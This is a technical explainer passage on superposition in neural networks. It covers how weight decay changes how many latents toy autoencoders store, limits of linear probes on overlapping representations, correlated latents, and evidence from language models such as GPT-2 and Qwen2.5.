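### Storing more latents than dimensions

Weight decay can also determine how many latents a network stores when there are more latents than dimensions. The standard toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, takes n numbers x₁ to x_n. Each number stands for one latent and is usually zero. The network compresses them into m dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

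h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that stores latent i. The reconstruction of that latent is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² · xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) · xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over j ≠ i

The sum is interference from other latents whose directions overlap with wᵢ. With two latents and a single dimension, the network can set w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0:

| x₁, x₂ | h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
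| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The ReLU removes the negative interference, so errors occur only when both latents are active. If each is independently active in 1% of inputs, both are active in one of every 10,000 inputs.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how many latents a model stores. The model had between 10 and 100 dimensions for 1,000 latents, some more frequent than others. They counted a latent as stored if its vector was longer than ½. With small weight decay, the model stored nearly all the latents, along overlapping directions. With large weight decay, it stored about as many latents as it had dimensions, usually the most frequent ones.

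Weight decay removes rare latents most easily. If a latent is active in one input in 1,000, leaving it out adds only about 0.0013 to the model's squared error, so a modest penalty on its weights can outweigh the benefit of storing it.

However, the "small" end of their range includes negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1 and so directly encourages the model to store everything. Their main comparison used a weight decay of −1 for strong superposition and 0.1 for weak superposition, so it exaggerates the effect of turning weight decay off.

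Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model without weight decay and found that it still left latents out if it was too narrow. Leaving out a latent adds a fixed error, while storing it adds interference that shrinks as the width grows. With E latents active at a time on average, the model starts to store all n latents at a width of roughly

E · ln(n/E)

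For 10,000 latents with 50 active, this comes to about 265 dimensions. Below that width, the model stored only some of the latents, even when all were equally frequent, but it always stored more latents than it had dimensions. When frequencies differed, it stored the rarest latents last. Weight decay would presumably raise the required width, because it adds another penalty for storing a latent, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

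### A fixed total for linear probes

For a linear probe, the trade between a few clean latents and many overlapping ones is exact if the latents are uncorrelated. Rescale each latent to have variance 1. The best linear probe for latent i, fitted to h, then has

forward R² = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

If the network uses all m dimensions, the forward R² scores of the latents always add up to m, because their sum is the trace of (WWᵀ)⁻¹WWᵀ. In the example with one dimension, both latents have a score of 0.5.

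If a network stores 1,000 latents equally in 100 dimensions, each has a forward R² of 0.1. If strong weight decay instead leaves 100 latents with a dimension each, those have a forward R² of 1 and the other 900 have a forward R² of 0. The total is the same, but the network no longer represents those 900 latents. A nonlinear method could have recovered many of them from the overlapping representation if few latents were active at once.

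### Why a linear code can defeat a linear probe

A probe can sometimes answer yes-or-no questions even when R² is low. In the one-dimensional example, checking whether h is above ½ detects the first latent unless both latents are active. But this kind of probe can also fail when directions overlap.

Five latents can be represented in two dimensions by vectors of length 1, w₁ to w₅, that point to the corners of a regular pentagon in order. If at most two latents are active at a time, there are 16 combinations, and each lands on a different point, so a nonlinear method can identify them all. But no linear probe can detect latent 1 in every combination. When latents 1 and 3 are active together, their sum is 0.62 · w₂, which lies on the straight line between 0, where no latent is active, and w₂, where only latent 2 is active. The probe would have to output "no" at both ends of this line and "yes"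 in between, which is impossible for a weighted sum with a threshold.

The encoding is perfectly linear, since h = Wx, but latent 1 isn't linearly decodable. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that researchers often confuse the two properties. They compare how many dimensions each kind of readout needs if k of n latents are active:

| Readout | Dimensions needed, up to a constant | n = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
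|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k · ln(n/k) | about 920 |
| Linear, with a small error | (k²/ln k) · ln(n/k) | about 20,000 |

A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions, which is enough for the first but not the second. These numbers are only rough estimates, because they were calculated with the unknown constants set to 1.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) points out that the number of latents a linear decoder can recover with small error still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The tighter limit is on how many latents can be active at once. With a million latents and 4,096 dimensions, the same formulas allow about 38 active latents for a linear readout and about 545 for a nonlinear one.

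A probe can also be right on every combination in its training data and fail on new ones. In the pentagon, suppose the training data never include latent 1 together with latent 3 or 4. A probe that checks whether the activation along w₁ exceeds 0.8 is then right on all 14 remaining combinations, but it misses latent 1 in both of the new ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that probes fail in this way on new combinations. A method that was given the true directions and searched for the best explanation of each input recovered the latents almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders did badly, largely because they had learned the wrong directions.

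Making the features larger doesn't make the latents easier to recover. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that rescaling the activations multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor.

### Correlated latents

The fixed total no longer holds when latents are correlated, because one direction can then help predict several of them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. A linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular. Months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages, so the overlap between their directions often helped predict which months were present.

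Weight decay favors projecting the data onto its m largest principal components over storing the n latents separately. Storing them separately and filtering out the interference with a ReLU requires each latent's direction to have a length of about 1, so the sum of squared weights is about n. For the projection, the sum is only m. If the latents are correlated strongly enough for those components to capture most of their variance, the projection is nearly as accurate and has a much smaller weight penalty.

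Prieto and colleagues' evidence on weight decay is visual, and they don't report how linear R² changed with λ. Words with related meanings formed clusters in a narrow autoencoder. The clusters weakened in a wider autoencoder and reappeared when it had weight decay. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed the paper's test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

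Relying on correlations can also make a latent harder to recover when its usual context is missing. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" reasonably well in real passages but hardly at all when the word appeared alone. A probe for such a word partly detects its usual context. As with the two correlated targets, what latents share can stay readable while the differences between them are lost.

### Do language models make the same trade?

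Language models seem to store many overlapping latents even with ordinary weight decay. Liu and colleagues examined the output weights of four model families, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and treated each token as a latent. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions. The average squared overlap between tokens' directions was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as in the toy model with strong superposition.

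Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce superposition in language models too, but they didn't train any at different values of λ. Han and colleagues' probes for sentiment and topic generally improved with more weight decay, but those latents are common. Probes on the same models for rare latents, such as particular people or places, might get worse with more weight decay.
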